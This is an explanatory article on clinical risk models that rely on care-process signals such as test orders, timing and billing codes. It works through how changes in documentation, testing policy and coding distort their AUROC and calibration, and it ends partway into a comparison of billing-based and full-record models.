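# Clinical prediction models that learn care processes, and how changes in documentation break them

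## How a medical record is made and what a model can learn from it

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses a patient's medical record to estimate the probability of an outcome, such as dying in hospital or returning within 30 days of going home. Hospitals use these probabilities to decide which patients to watch more closely. Developers build the models from electronic health records, the databases where hospitals and clinics keep orders, test results, notes and bills. Nurses, physicians, laboratory staff and billing coders fill these databases while treating patients and collecting payment, rarely with a future model in mind. Their entries describe both the patient's illness and how the hospital works, including who orders which test, at what hour, in what wording and under which payment rule. If working habits change while the patients stay the same, predictions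 that relied on those habits may go wrong.

### One patient, from the front door to the bill

A hypothetical 68-year-old man with Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, walks into an emergency department at ten in the morning with chest pain. A clerk enters his age, address and insurer. A triage nurse, who decides which patients can wait, measures his heart rate (104 beats a minute) and blood pressure, types "chest pain" as the main complaint and gives him a level on the Emergency Severity Index, a five-step scale on which 1 is the most urgent. At the academic hospital in *Effectiveness of Resident Physicians as Triage Liaison Providers*, every patient with this complaint has an electrocardiogram, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, during triage. Guidelines call for it within ten minutes of first contact, according to *Advances in Diagnosis and Therapeutic Guidance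 for Acute Coronary Syndrome*.

The troponin order comes next. Troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, and the order is an instruction to the laboratory with a name and a time, here 10:12. About forty minutes later the analyser reports 41 nanograms per litre. Physicians compare this result with a limit that 99 of 100 healthy people stay below. *Adherence to Accelerated Diagnostic Protocol for Chest Pain in Five Emergency Departments* gives that limit as 18 for the test used at five Canadian hospitals. A value above the limit means the heart muscle is injured, but it doesn't by itself establish a heart attack. *Contemporary Management of Acute Coronary Syndromes in the Cardiac Intensive Care Unit* explains that the injury counts as acute only if repeated measurements rise or fall, and that a heart attack also requires evidence that the muscle is short of blood.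 Sepsis, heart failure and failing kidneys can also raise troponin. The second sample, taken three hours after the first, measures 190. Based on the man's pain and the rise in troponin, the physician diagnoses a heart attack without the typical "ST elevation" on the electrocardiogram and admits him.

The physician then writes this down, and most use a note template or smart phrase, which is prewritten text or a set of fields inserted with a short command. A few keystrokes can produce a complete description of a normal heart examination or copy the day's laboratory values into the note. The American College of Emergency Physicians' *2023 Emergency Department Evaluation and Management Guidelines* (2022) passes on advice to cut back on template links that pull in data automatically, because they add to "note bloat" but provide little clinical value.

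Other clinicians use an ambient AI scribe, software that records the consultation and drafts a note for the clinician to edit and sign. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) describes the stages of this process. A microphone records the sound, speech-recognition software transcribes it and tries to label the speakers, and a language model writes a draft from the transcript and instructions about format. Each stage works only from the previous stage's output, so the draft may omit a swollen ankle that the physician notices but never mentions aloud, whereas a template can insert "no swelling" by default.

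After discharge, a coder translates the clinical notes into diagnosis codes. The code for this man's heart attack is I21.4. According to CCO, a coding-education site, the current rule is that coders assign this code when the clinician has documented the diagnosis, and do not infer it from blood markers and a missing ST elevation alone. The 190 in the laboratory file therefore produces no code until a physician documents a diagnosis. Hospitals run clinical documentation improvement (CDI) programs partly for this reason. Their staff read charts and prompt clinicians to record diagnoses in the detail that coding and payment require. If the physician has written "fluid overload, gave furosemide", a CDI specialist may ask whether the patient had acute heart failure and, if so, what type. If the physician confirms it, the record gains a diagnosis even though the man's condition has not changed.

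### How US payment depends on the entries

The emergency physician bills for the visit with an evaluation-and-management (E/M) code, which grades a clinician's visit by complexity or time. E/M codes are grouped into categories such as office visits, hospital care and consultations, each divided into levels (Industrial Commission of Arizona, 2026). Emergency visits run from 99281 to 99285, and ACEP states that since January 2023 the level has depended on medical decision-making alone, meaning the problems the physician addressed, the data the physician reviewed and the risk of the decisions. The length of the history and examination in the note no longer counts. Each unique test counts towards the data element, and a troponin order typically accompanies an evaluation for something life-threatening, which supports a high level even if the final diagnosis is harmless. Medicare pays more for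 higher levels. AAEM, a professional society of emergency physicians, lists the practice-expense part of the 2026 Medicare fee as 0.05 units for code 99281 and 0.65 for 99285.

Medicare pays the hospital one amount for the admission itself, according to *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), a fact sheet from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. The amount depends on the patient's diagnosis-related group (DRG), the payment category of a US hospital admission. The group depends mainly on the principal diagnosis, up to 24 secondary diagnoses and up to 25 procedures, according to *Hospital Acute Inpatient Services Payment System* (2024) from MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare payment. Most groups split in two or three according to whether a secondary diagnosis counts as a complication or a major complication.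 For example, in CMS's *Defining the Medicare Severity Diagnosis Related Groups (MS DRGs)*, a heart attack patient who leaves the hospital alive falls into group 280 with a major complication, 281 with a lesser one and 282 with neither.

Medicare multiplies the hospital's base rate by the weight assigned to the patient's group. MedPAC gives national base rates for fiscal year 2026 of $6,753 for operating costs and $524 for capital, a total of $7,277 before local adjustments. If the physician's reply about heart failure moved our patient into a group with a hypothetical weight 0.5 higher, the hospital would receive about $3,640 more for the same stay.

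All this assumes that the man has traditional Medicare, which pays for each service or stay. In 2025, 55 percent of eligible beneficiaries were instead in Medicare Advantage, where Medicare pays a private plan a monthly sum for each member, as MedPAC's *Medicare Advantage Program Payment System* (2024) describes. Medicare adjusts that sum with a risk score calculated from age, sex, past diagnoses and some other circumstances. A hierarchical condition category (HCC) is a group of diagnoses that raises the score. If the monthly base payment were $1,000, a category that raised the score from 1.0 to 1.2 would bring the plan another $200.

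Plans thus gain from both complete and excessive coding. Coding intensity is the number and severity of diagnoses, or the level of service, that providers and plans bill for patients in a given state of health. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2025) uses the term more narrowly, for the tendency of a person to receive more diagnosis codes in a private plan than they would in traditional Medicare. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) lists fraudulent data as one cause and more comprehensive documentation as another, since physicians in traditional Medicare may leave out diagnoses that do not affect their fee.

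### The order and the result

The database holds both the troponin order and the troponin result, and a developer can feed both to a model, but they are different kinds of signal. A physiological signal is a measurement of the patient's body, such as the troponin result of 190 or the heart rate of 104. A care-process signal is a record of something clinicians or institutions did, such as the troponin order, the hour it was placed, a billing code, or a template phrase.

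| Entry | Who makes it | Purpose at the time | Kind of signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate, blood pressure | Triage nurse | Deciding who can wait | Physiological, though the choice and hour of measurement belong to the care process |
| Troponin order | Nurse under a protocol, or physician | Getting the blood tested | Care-process |
| Troponin result | Laboratory analyser | Confirming or excluding heart damage | Physiological |
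| Visit note | Physician, often with a template or scribe | Informing colleagues, supporting the bill | Mixed |
| Diagnosis code | Coder, from the physician's wording | Payment and statistics | Care-process, with the illness behind it |
| Charge | Billing staff and software | Payment | Care-process |

The last row alone can contain a lot of information. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a heart-attack patient's first-day charges: two troponin tests, an electrocardiogram, aspirin, heparin, a top-level emergency visit, and a room with heart monitoring. A cardiologist could guess the diagnosis from this list, even though it contains no test results.

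Still, the two kinds of signal can be hard to separate, because an order can reflect a lot of judgement or almost none. At the Italian hospital in *Diagnostic anticipation to reduce emergency department length of stay*, triage nurses ordered a fixed set of blood tests, including troponin, for every eligible patient with chest pain before a physician had seen them. The nurses did this between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. on alternate weeks. During those hours, a troponin order therefore meant that the patient had chest pain. In the other weeks, it presumably meant that a physician had seen the patient and was worried about the heart, but the database entry could look identical. An order made outside any protocol at 3 a.m., for a patient already on the ward, would suggest even more worry.

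Statisticians use the term "informative observation" when the fact or timing of a measurement gives information about the patient beyond the measured value. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues classify data by the clinical judgement involved. They call non-routine orders, prescriptions and diagnoses "clinician-initiated" and group routine orders with physiological measurements. Under the definitions used here, a routine order is still a care-process signal, but a weak one for as long as it stays routine. Both schemes are hard to apply because large databases seldom record which orders were routine, so researchers have to guess from how common the orders are.

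Even the physiological signals in the database depend on people's choices. *A Framework for Understanding Bias and Real-World Clinical Electronic Health Record Data*, by Lee, Lehmann and colleagues, arranges the sources of bias in seven levels. Four of them come before anyone extracts data: who gets to see a clinician, what care they receive, how staff measure, and how staff document and code.

### How developers train and test a risk model

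A developer starts with past patients whose outcomes are already in the record. For each one, the developer fixes a moment of prediction, say the end of the first day, gathers the entries made before it as inputs, and attaches what happened afterwards. A fitting procedure then searches for the weights that bring the predicted risks closest to those outcomes. When a new patient arrives, the software applies the same weights to the new entries. Logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, computes

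risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with for instance z = −4 + 1.5 × (1 if someone ordered troponin, otherwise 0) + 0.01 × (troponin result, or 0 if there is none).

With the invented weights used here, a patient for whom nobody ordered the test has a predicted risk of 1.8 percent. If the test was ordered, the predicted risk is 35 percent with a result of 190 and 7.8 percent with a reassuring result of 3. Even the reassuring result gives more than four times the risk without an order, because most of the rise comes from someone having been worried enough to order the test. The physician may have stopped worrying after seeing the normal result. The fitting procedure gives weight to whatever went together with the outcome in the old records, whether it reflects physiology or habit. The formal account of failure centres on what happens to those weights when habits change.

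The outcome label is the recorded event that a developer trains the model to predict, and it may be a billing code. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 patients with chest pain have a heart attack. Coders assign the heart-attack code to 50 of the 60 and, wrongly, to 5 patients whose troponin rose for another reason, which gives 55 labeled heart attacks. The next year, another 60 in 1,000 have a heart attack, but CDI staff have been sending prompts, and coders now assign the code to 58 of them and again to 5 patients who did not have one. The number of labeled heart attacks rises 15 percent, to 63, although heart attacks have not become more common. Some labels also leak into the inputs. DRGs 280 to 282 are for heart-attack patients who left hospital alive, and CMS assigns those who died to 283 to 285, so if a developer includes the DRG among the inputs of a model for death in hospital, the inputs already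 contain the outcome for these patients.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is one of two performance measures that recur throughout the literature. It is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, a model might predict risks of 40 and 10 percent for two patients who die, and 30, 5 and 2 percent for three who survive. These patients form six pairs of one who died and one who survived. The model ranks five pairs correctly and fails only on the pair where the patient with a 10 percent risk died and the patient with a 30 percent risk survived, so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

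Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model gives 100 patients a risk of 10 percent each and 10 of them die, it is well calibrated for that group; if 5 die, it has overstated the risk twofold. A model can have a good AUROC and poor calibration, or the reverse. Halving all five predictions in the earlier example would change the calibration but leave the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, the same. A new documentation rule that adds a diagnosis to everybody's record may shift all the predicted risks together and barely change the ranking. A study that reports only the AUROC would then miss the change in calibration.

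### Two questions for the evidence

A documentation shift is a change in what is recorded, or how, without a matching change in patients. A US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) document on fiscal year 2020 describes an adjustment to Medicare hospital payments for changes in documentation and coding that "do not reflect real changes in case-mix", the blend of illnesses and severity among a hospital's patients.

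Like the payment officials, researchers on this subject must therefore first ask whether the record changed without a matching change in the patients. A rise in heart-failure codes after a CDI program starts is not enough to answer that question, because sicker patients might have arrived in the same months. Researchers need a measure that the new documentation habit does not affect, such as laboratory values or deaths, or a comparison group whose clinicians kept the old habit.

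The other question is whether anyone tested the same fixed model on records from before and after the change and compared the AUROC, the calibration or, preferably, both. The usual test does not make this comparison. Developers often set aside a random fifth or tenth of their patients for testing, and those patients come from the same years as the training patients, with the same templates and payment rules. A study of billing codes can answer the first question without testing a model. When a study shows a clear decline in a model's performance, the first question can remain open, because new treatments or a different mix of patients could also have caused the decline.

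## Why care-process signals predict outcomes, and how the prediction fails

Patients with an order for a troponin test have more heart attacks than patients without one, and a model can learn this from past records even though the order doesn't cause heart attacks. The patient's illness leads to both. It causes pain or an abnormal electrocardiogram, which raises the clinician's concern and makes an order more likely. Local rules also affect ordering, for instance when a triage protocol requires the test for everyone with chest pain. In the diagram below, each arrow runs from a cause to its effect.

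```
illness → clinician's concern → order ← local rules
illness → test result ← order
illness → outcome
```

The result depends on the order because the record contains a result only if someone ordered the test. The diagram leaves out treatment, which may follow from the result and change the outcome.

An order reflects both the patient and the hospital, but the model receives only a 1 or a 0. The fitting procedure still gives that entry weight. According to *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026), it does not distinguish clues about the patient's state from judgements clinicians have already made.

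Many statisticians see this as an opportunity. In *Informative presence and observation in routine health data*, Sisk, Lin and colleagues (2020) reviewed methods for clinical risk prediction that deal with informative observation. In their abstract in the symposium volume *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers*, they explain that these methods are of interest because a model that uses the type, timing and frequency of data collection may be more accurate.

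The arrow from local rules causes the difficulty. In *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018) draw a square node beside every mechanism that they expect to differ between hospitals, and they call a model stable if its predictions do not depend on any square node. Their example is a model that diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Smoking causes lung cancer and heart disease, and doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers because of the risk of heart disease, but smoking is not recorded. Aspirin use is therefore a clue to smoking, much as an order is a clue to a clinician's concern, and the strength of the clue depends on how doctors prescribe.

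Dropping aspirin from the inputs doesn't solve the problem, because aspirin relieves chest pain. Where more smokers take it, fewer patients with lung cancer report pain, so the link between chest pain and lung cancer also varies with the prescribing policy. In this example no subset of the recorded inputs is stable, so Subbaswamy and colleagues built a method that removes the influence of the policy instead of dropping the variable.

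### The same order under three testing policies

A small invented example gives the size of the problem. Of 1,000 patients, 100 are ill and 900 are well. Clinicians order a test for 80 percent of the ill and 10 percent of the well, which makes 80 orders for ill patients and 90 for well ones. Bayes' rule turns these testing rates into the risk for a patient with an order and for a patient without one:

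P(ill given order) = (0.80 × 0.10) / (0.80 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90) = 0.08 / 0.17 = 47%

P(ill given no order) = (0.20 × 0.10) / (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90) = 0.02 / 0.83 = 2.4%

A model with the order as its only input learns these two numbers. Its AUROC is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen ill patient above a randomly chosen well one, counting ties as half. In 72 percent of pairs (0.80 × 0.90), only the ill patient has an order, so the model ranks the pair correctly. In 26 percent, both patients or neither have an order, so they tie. The AUROC is therefore 0.72 + 0.26 / 2 = 0.85.

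Now suppose the hospital mandates testing, as hospitals under quality measures sometimes do, and clinicians test 95 percent of the ill and 60 percent of the well. Or suppose a shortage of test kits halves testing, to 40 percent of the ill and 5 percent of the well. In both cases the patients are the same as before, and the hospital keeps using the old model.

| | Original habits | Mandate | Testing halved |
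|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients with an order (of 100) | 80 | 95 | 40 |
| Well patients with an order (of 900) | 90 | 540 | 45 |
| True risk with an order | 47% | 15% | 47% |
| True risk without an order | 2.4% | 1.4% | 6.6% |
| AUROC of the old model | 0.85 | 0.675 | 0.675 |
| Mean prediction of the old model | 10% | 31% | 6% |
| Patients who are ill | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The AUROC falls by exactly the same amount in both cases, but the old model overestimates risk under the mandate and underestimates it when testing is halved. Under the mandate, the model still assigns a 47 percent risk to everyone with an order, three times the true risk, and its mean prediction is 31 percent when 10 percent of patients are ill. When testing is halved, patients with an order have the same risk as before, but the risk among patients without one almost triples while the model still puts it at 2.4 percent.

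The odds form of Bayes' rule shows why. The odds of illness after seeing an order equal the odds before (1 to 9) multiplied by the ratio of the testing rate in ill patients to the rate in patients without the illness. That ratio was 80/10, or 8. The mandate reduces it to 95/60, or about 1.6, whereas halving both rates leaves it at 8.

The difference matters to a hospital that acts on the predictions. Suppose the software alerts a nurse whenever the predicted risk exceeds 20 percent. Under the original habits, it produces 170 alerts and misses 20 of the 100 ill patients. Under the mandate, it produces 635 alerts, 540 of them for well patients. When testing is halved, it produces only 85 alerts and misses 60 of the ill patients.

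Refitting the model on new records would correct the probabilities in both cases, but it would not restore the AUROC, because a model with a single yes-or-no input has only one sensible way to rank patients. However, because of the mandate, the database now holds results for 635 patients instead of 170, and a model that used those results might rank patients better than the old one did.

### Types of distribution shift

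*Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* defines a dataset shift as a difference between the training and test data in the joint distribution of the inputs x and the outcome y, or how often each combination of the two occurs. This distribution equals P(x) × P(y given x), and also P(y) × P(x given y). The standard types of shift differ in which of these factors changes.

| Type | What changes | What stays the same | Hypothetical case |
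|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x) | P(y given x) | More old patients arrive, with the same risk at each age |
| Target shift, also called label or prior probability shift | P(y) | P(x given y) | An outbreak makes an illness more common, with the same symptoms |
| Concept shift | P(y given x) | P(x) | A new drug saves patients whose measurements look as they did before |
| Conditional shift | P(x given y) | P(y) | The testing mandate |

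Both changes in the testing example are conditional shifts, because the share of ill patients stays at 10 percent while the records of ill and well patients change. A change in the number of orders does not by itself make them covariate shifts. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, make this point with a similar example, in which a model classifies a disease from age, the presence of a test order and the test result. Methods that let the inputs vary but hold the risk given those inputs fixed do not apply to a change in testing policy, because the policy alters that risk.

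Thams and colleagues describe a change in policy by adding one number to the log-odds that an ill patient is tested and another to the log-odds that a well patient is tested. The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). The mandate above adds 1.6 for the ill and 2.6 for the well, while halving the tests subtracts 1.8 for the ill and 0.7 for the well. If the two numbers have no limits, the worst policy for the model tests every well patient and no ill ones. No hospital would do this, so Thams and colleagues set limits and look for the worst policy within them. The result depends on those limits, which have to come from someone who knows the hospital.

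Other names refer to the cause of a shift rather than its mathematical form. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria list "policy shift" among the known types. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues, 2025) uses "clinical presence" for the whole process by which patients and the health system interact and produce observations. A clinical presence shift is a change in that process, for example when a model moves to a hospital with different ordering habits.

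*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, sorts the causes of dataset shift into changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour. Documentation shifts fall mainly under technology, which includes new record software and note templates, and under behaviour, which includes payment incentives and new order sets (bundles of orders that a clinician places together). The letter's supplement warns that orders placed routinely as part of a set may inflate risk scores, which is another form of the problem in the table's mandate column. The cause of a shift does not determine its type, though. In the same month, a new payment rule may change how often coders record an illness, which patients get a code, and what the code implies about a patient's risk.

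### Predictor, outcome label and inclusion rule

Documentation can enter a model as a predictor, as the outcome label, or through the rule that decides whose records go into the dataset. In the testing example so far, it has entered only as a predictor, because the example is based on knowing which patients are ill. In practice, databases usually hold only what staff recorded.

Suppose the label is a positive test result on file, and the test never errs. An ill patient whom nobody tests is then labelled healthy. Under the original testing habits, 80 patients have the label, and all of them have a test order. Of the other 920, 830 have no order, so the measured AUROC is (1 + 830/920) / 2, or 0.95, while the true figure is still 0.85. The increase comes entirely from counting the 20 untested ill patients as correctly predicted to be healthy.

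Halving the number of tests makes the model worse at identifying ill patients, but its measured performance improves. A model fitted to this label predicts a risk of 47 percent for patients with a test order and zero for those without one. After the cut, 40 of the 85 patients with an order (47 percent) test positive, and nobody without an order can test positive, so the calibration looks perfect. The measured AUROC rises to 0.98, but the AUROC for the real illness drops to 0.675, and 60 of the 100 ill patients have a predicted risk of zero. A hospital that monitored the model with its own label would not see this problem. Running a fixed model across a change in documentation is therefore not enough to detect the failure if the label changed too.

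Billing codes raise the same problem. Finlayson and colleagues cite, in their supplement, a study by Gohil and colleagues of US sepsis diagnoses before and after CMS introduced new sepsis codes and payment groups. Recorded severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, and reported mortality among these patients fell. A model that predicted sepsis codes would have appeared to miss a sudden rise in sepsis.

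The fall in mortality suggests that changes in coding also affect which patients are included in the data. A developer who wants to predict death among patients with sepsis may select those patients by their codes. If coders begin to assign the sepsis code to milder cases, the average risk in the selected group falls even if no patient's risk has changed. Similarly, in the testing example, a dataset limited to patients with a test on file contains 170 patients before the mandate, 47 percent of them ill, and 635 afterwards, 15 percent of them ill. Such a shift can disrupt even a model that uses only physiological inputs, because the heart rates and laboratory values now come from a different group of people. Removing orders and codes from the inputs does not prevent this if they still determine which patients are included.

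*A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* notes that different eligibility criteria may cause covariate, prior probability and concept shift at once. It also cautions that similar distributions of predictors and outcomes in two datasets do not rule out a shift. *Causality matters in medical imaging* treats sample selection bias as a separate mechanism from dataset shift because the remedy may differ.

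### When a documentation shift does no harm

Finlayson and colleagues define dataset shift as occurring when a system performs worse because the data it is used on differ from the data it was developed on. A purely distributional definition also counts differences that do no harm, and documentation shifts often should be harmless.

A change in documentation does not affect a model that does not depend on the changed entry, provided that staff treat patients as before. For example, if a hospital adopts a template with a longer heart examination, a model that predicts death from age and laboratory values is unaffected.

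A shift is also harmless if the changed entry carried no information beyond the model's other inputs. Suppose a hospital has 500 patients over 65, of whom 16 percent are ill, and 500 younger patients, of whom 4 percent are ill. It tests a random half of the older patients and a random tenth of the younger ones. Within each age group, test orders are then unrelated to illness, so a well-fitted model that includes both age and the order gives the order no weight. Its predictions remain correct if the hospital starts testing everyone. A model without access to age would have used the order as a substitute and learned a risk of 14 percent for patients with an order. Under universal testing, it would predict 14 percent for everyone, when 10 percent are ill.

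Finally, a shift may be small, or clinicians may still test selectively after it. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, examined this with a model for diagnosing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The data came from 278,947 emergency visits at one hospital, where clinicians ordered a particular laboratory test for 11 percent of patients. They searched 10,000 held-out patients for the subgroups on which the model was least accurate, letting the pattern of test orders vary but keeping demographics and the share of sepsis fixed. They then applied the model at a second hospital in the same network, where the patients were similar but clinicians ordered the test for 23 percent of them.

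Accuracy was lower at the second hospital, close to what the method had estimated in advance, but the loss was small even though the ordering rate was twice as high. Performance fell further in subgroups where orders and sepsis were less closely related. Subbaswamy and colleagues conclude that the model would perform worse at hospitals that test widely instead of selectively. This agrees with the arithmetic above, where the damage depends on who receives the extra tests as well as how many there are.

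This reassuring result rests on accuracy, but only 2.1 percent of the patients had sepsis, so a model that never diagnosed it would be 97.9 percent accurate. The comparison did not measure calibration, which can worsen seriously even when accuracy falls only slightly. Thams and colleagues also object to searching for the worst subgroups, because the search can find unrealistic ones. In their simple testing example, the worst fifth of patients corresponded to a hospital that always tests the healthy and never the sick. This objection does not apply to the comparison with the second hospital, whose ordering pattern was real.

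### The case for using process signals

Clinicians know things that nobody writes down in a usable form, such as that a patient looks grey or that the family is unusually worried. An order may be the only trace of that knowledge. This is the main argument against training models on physiology alone, which may seem the safest approach.

Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, illustrated this argument by simulating 20,000 patients whose outcome depended on two factors. Doctors could measure and record the first factor, but the second never appeared in the record. Whether a doctor measured the first factor depended on both, and about half of the patients had no measurement. A model that used the available measurements and an indicator for missing ones reached a c-statistic (the same quantity as the AUROC here) of 0.699, compared with 0.663 for a model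 that had the measurement for every patient. The first model predicted better because the missingness indicator also reflected the unrecorded factor.

Groenwold then applied the model with the indicator to new patients from the same population, but varied which patients doctors measured. When doctors measured everyone, the c-statistic was 0.663 and the predictions were on average 10 percentage points too high. When they measured nobody, every patient got the same prediction, about 15 points too low on average. The results were most misleading when doctors measured a random half of patients. The average prediction was only about 2 points too low, but the c-statistic had fallen to 0.541, little better than chance.

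Multiple imputation, an alternative, replaces missing values with plausible ones and ignores the fact that they were missing. It did worse than the indicator under the old habits, scoring 0.622, but better when measurement became random, scoring 0.663. The data are invented, so the effect sizes can't be applied to any particular hospital, but the trade-off is general. Groenwold adds that the model itself can change measurement habits. If doctors see on a printed score chart that a missing cholesterol value lowers the predicted risk, they may begin to measure cholesterol for different reasons, and a missing value will no longer mean what it did. He considers this less likely when software calculates the score in the background.

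Jeanselme and colleagues dispute the common assumption that ignoring process signals makes models more portable. They predicted deaths in intensive care from laboratory tests in the first 24 hours, training on patients admitted on weekdays and testing on those admitted at weekends, when staff order tests in a different pattern. A model that also learned the timing and choice of tests held up better than models that ignored them. This is real evidence against the assumption, but the change was mild. Weekday and weekend staff work under the same laboratory rules and use the same record software, and a mandate that quadruples testing would be a much larger change. Patients admitted at weekends may also differ in how ill they are, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of ordering habits.

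Removing every signal that might shift also weakens a model's predictions. In a comparison across several hospitals, Subbaswamy and Saria's *I-SPEC* (2020) found that a conservative model, which guarded against all the shifts considered, did not deteriorate at new hospitals but had a lower AUROC at every hospital than a model that guarded against fewer of them. A hospital whose habits rarely change would get weaker predictions every day in exchange for protection it seldom needed.

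A model restricted to measurements of the body is also vulnerable to changes in tests, software and patients. Finlayson and colleagues note in their supplement that older troponin tests were positive almost only in heart attacks, while newer, more sensitive ones are positive in a variety of conditions. A model that learned what detectable troponin meant under the old test would overstate the risk under the new one. They also cite a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from laboratory tests and vital signs. It suddenly lost accuracy when the hospital switched its data software from CareVue to MetaVision, because the new system stored identical measurements differently. In April 2020 the University of Michigan Hospital turned off a sepsis alert after the covid pandemic changed its mix of patients and therefore the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Of these three changes,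 only the software switch was a documentation shift.

Even if clinicians' habits never changed, a model that relies on process signals might not give early warning. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* asks whether a model works before clinicians have recognized the illness, which is when a warning would help them most. The troponin order is placed only after someone begins to suspect a heart problem. A model that depends on it may rank patients very well over a whole hospital stay but be of little use in the hours before that suspicion, so its developers need to report performance for that period separately.

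## Retrospective comparisons of care-process data with physiology

The examples so far assumed the strength of each care-process signal. Researchers can measure it in real records by predicting the same outcome from care-process data and from physiological measurements, then comparing the two. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, did this for 272 types of laboratory test at two large hospitals in Boston. They included the 669,452 patients who had an encounter between July 2005 and July 2006, were no older than 89, and had a known age and sex. The outcome was whether the hospitals' records listed the patient as alive in July 2009.

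Survival is a suitable outcome for this comparison because it doesn't depend on coders' decisions or payment rules. The hospitals learned of most deaths by matching patients' details against the Social Security Administration's death file, and errors in either source could prevent a match. The records did not include dates of death, so Agniel and colleagues could not model how long patients lived.

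### The order, its timing and its result

For each type of test, their first experiment used a logistic regression to predict survival from age, sex, race and whether the patient had an order for the test, but not the test's result. Having an order was significantly associated with survival for 233 of the 272 types (86 percent), even under a strict threshold that accounted for the many comparisons. For 211 of them, patients with an order were more likely to die. Blood gas tests, which clinicians often order for people who are struggling to breathe, had some of the strongest associations. For the other 22, patients with an order were more likely to survive. These included tests for cholesterol and prostate-specific antigen (a screening test for prostate cancer), which doctors at the two hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups.

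The second experiment compared the timing of tests with their results. For each patient and type of test, Agniel and colleagues picked one test at random from the final year and looked up the previous test of the same type, if there was one. They fitted several models for each type, all including age, sex and race. The physiological model added the result and the laboratory's flag for high or low values, and the timing model added the hour and day of the week of the order. For patients with two consecutive tests, each model also included the same details of the earlier test, and the timing model included the number of hours between the two. All were generalized additive models, a form of logistic regression that can fit a curve to an input instead of a straight line. A straight line would fit white-cell counts poorly, for instance, because both very low and very high counts are associated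 with lower survival.

The white-cell count, a blood test that can point to infection or leukaemia, is their detailed example. About a third of the patients had one. Of these, 92.9 percent survived, compared with 95.0 percent of the whole cohort, and the adjusted odds of death for patients with the test were 1.45 times the odds for those without it. The results themselves behaved as a physician would expect, with survival of 94.3 percent after a normal count, 86.7 percent after a low one and 87.9 percent after a high one. But the timing could cancel or reverse this pattern:

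| Normal count | Survival | Abnormal count | Survival if low | Survival if high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 4 a.m. | 85.4% | At 4 p.m. | 93.0% | 91.4% |
| On a Sunday | 87.8% | On a Wednesday | 87.4% | 88.8% |
| Less than a day after the last count | 78.9% | At least a year after the last count | 97.4% | 95.3% |

Doctors seldom order a blood count at 4 a.m., or a second one within a day, unless they think the patient is ill. Early-morning tests also come much more often from patients already admitted to hospital, so the hour of a test partly reflects where the patient was. Agniel and colleagues found that the setting explained some, but not all, of the association between hour and survival. In October 2018 the BMJ published a correction to their paper, *Biases in electronic health record data*, because the graph of survival by hour had a mislabelled scale. The vertical axis should run from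 0.6 to 1.0, and the correction did not change any results.

The study's best-known finding comes from the models that used two consecutive tests, which Agniel and colleagues could build for 210 types of test. For 36 types, neither timing nor results improved on age, sex and race. The timing model beat the physiological model for 118 of the remaining 174 types (68 percent), or 56 percent of all 210. For 127 types, a model that used both timing and results did better than either alone, so the two often carried different information.

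Much of timing's lead over test results comes from the interval between tests. In the models with only one test per patient, the result was the best single predictor for 106 of 248 test types and the hour for 104. With two tests, the interval was the best predictor for 76 of 210 types, the result for 56 and the hour for 47. A short interval probably reflects a clinician's worry more directly than the hour does, because it means someone wanted to recheck the value soon.

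The exceptions include both troponin tests, lactate and BNP, a marker of heart failure. Their results predicted three-year survival better than their timing did, and are highly informative about immediate danger. Timing was the better predictor for sodium, glucose, creatinine and platelets, among others. Clinicians order these tests for all kinds of patients, and the results are often normal. A single sodium value from a random day in the year is weak evidence about survival three years later, so it is not especially hard to find a better predictor.

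The count of 118 cannot support the broader claim that timing predicts better than physiology, because Agniel and colleagues compared one test at a time and never compared all the timing data with all the results. A physician learns far more from reading twenty results together than from any one of them, and a model might too. The 118 test types also overlap, with five entries for neutrophils and five for basophils, which are both kinds of white blood cell. The count also doesn't show how much better timing predicted for each test.

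Agniel and colleagues kept their models simple to isolate the two kinds of input, and did not aim for accurate predictions. They caution that the hour of a test is not purely a care-process signal, because some laboratory values rise and fall over the day in healthy people. When they repeated the analysis for readmission within 30 days, the timing model was more accurate for 56 of 70 test types (80 percent). That is a larger share than for survival, but readmission is partly a clinician's decision, so habits of care may shape the outcome as well as the inputs.

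### Bills compared with full records

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues came closer to a comparison of whole records. They used 42.9 million admissions of more than one day at 973 US hospitals between 2013 and 2018, from a commercial database that holds bills but no laboratory results, vital signs or notes. Their neural network used the patient's demographic details, facts known at admission such as the admitting physician's specialty, and a sequence of up to 100 charges from the first day. They compared its results with the best published results of Rajkomar and colleagues (2018), whose models used the full records of 216,221 patients, including notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

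| Outcome | Share of admissions in the billing data | AUROC, first-day charges | AUROC, full-record benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
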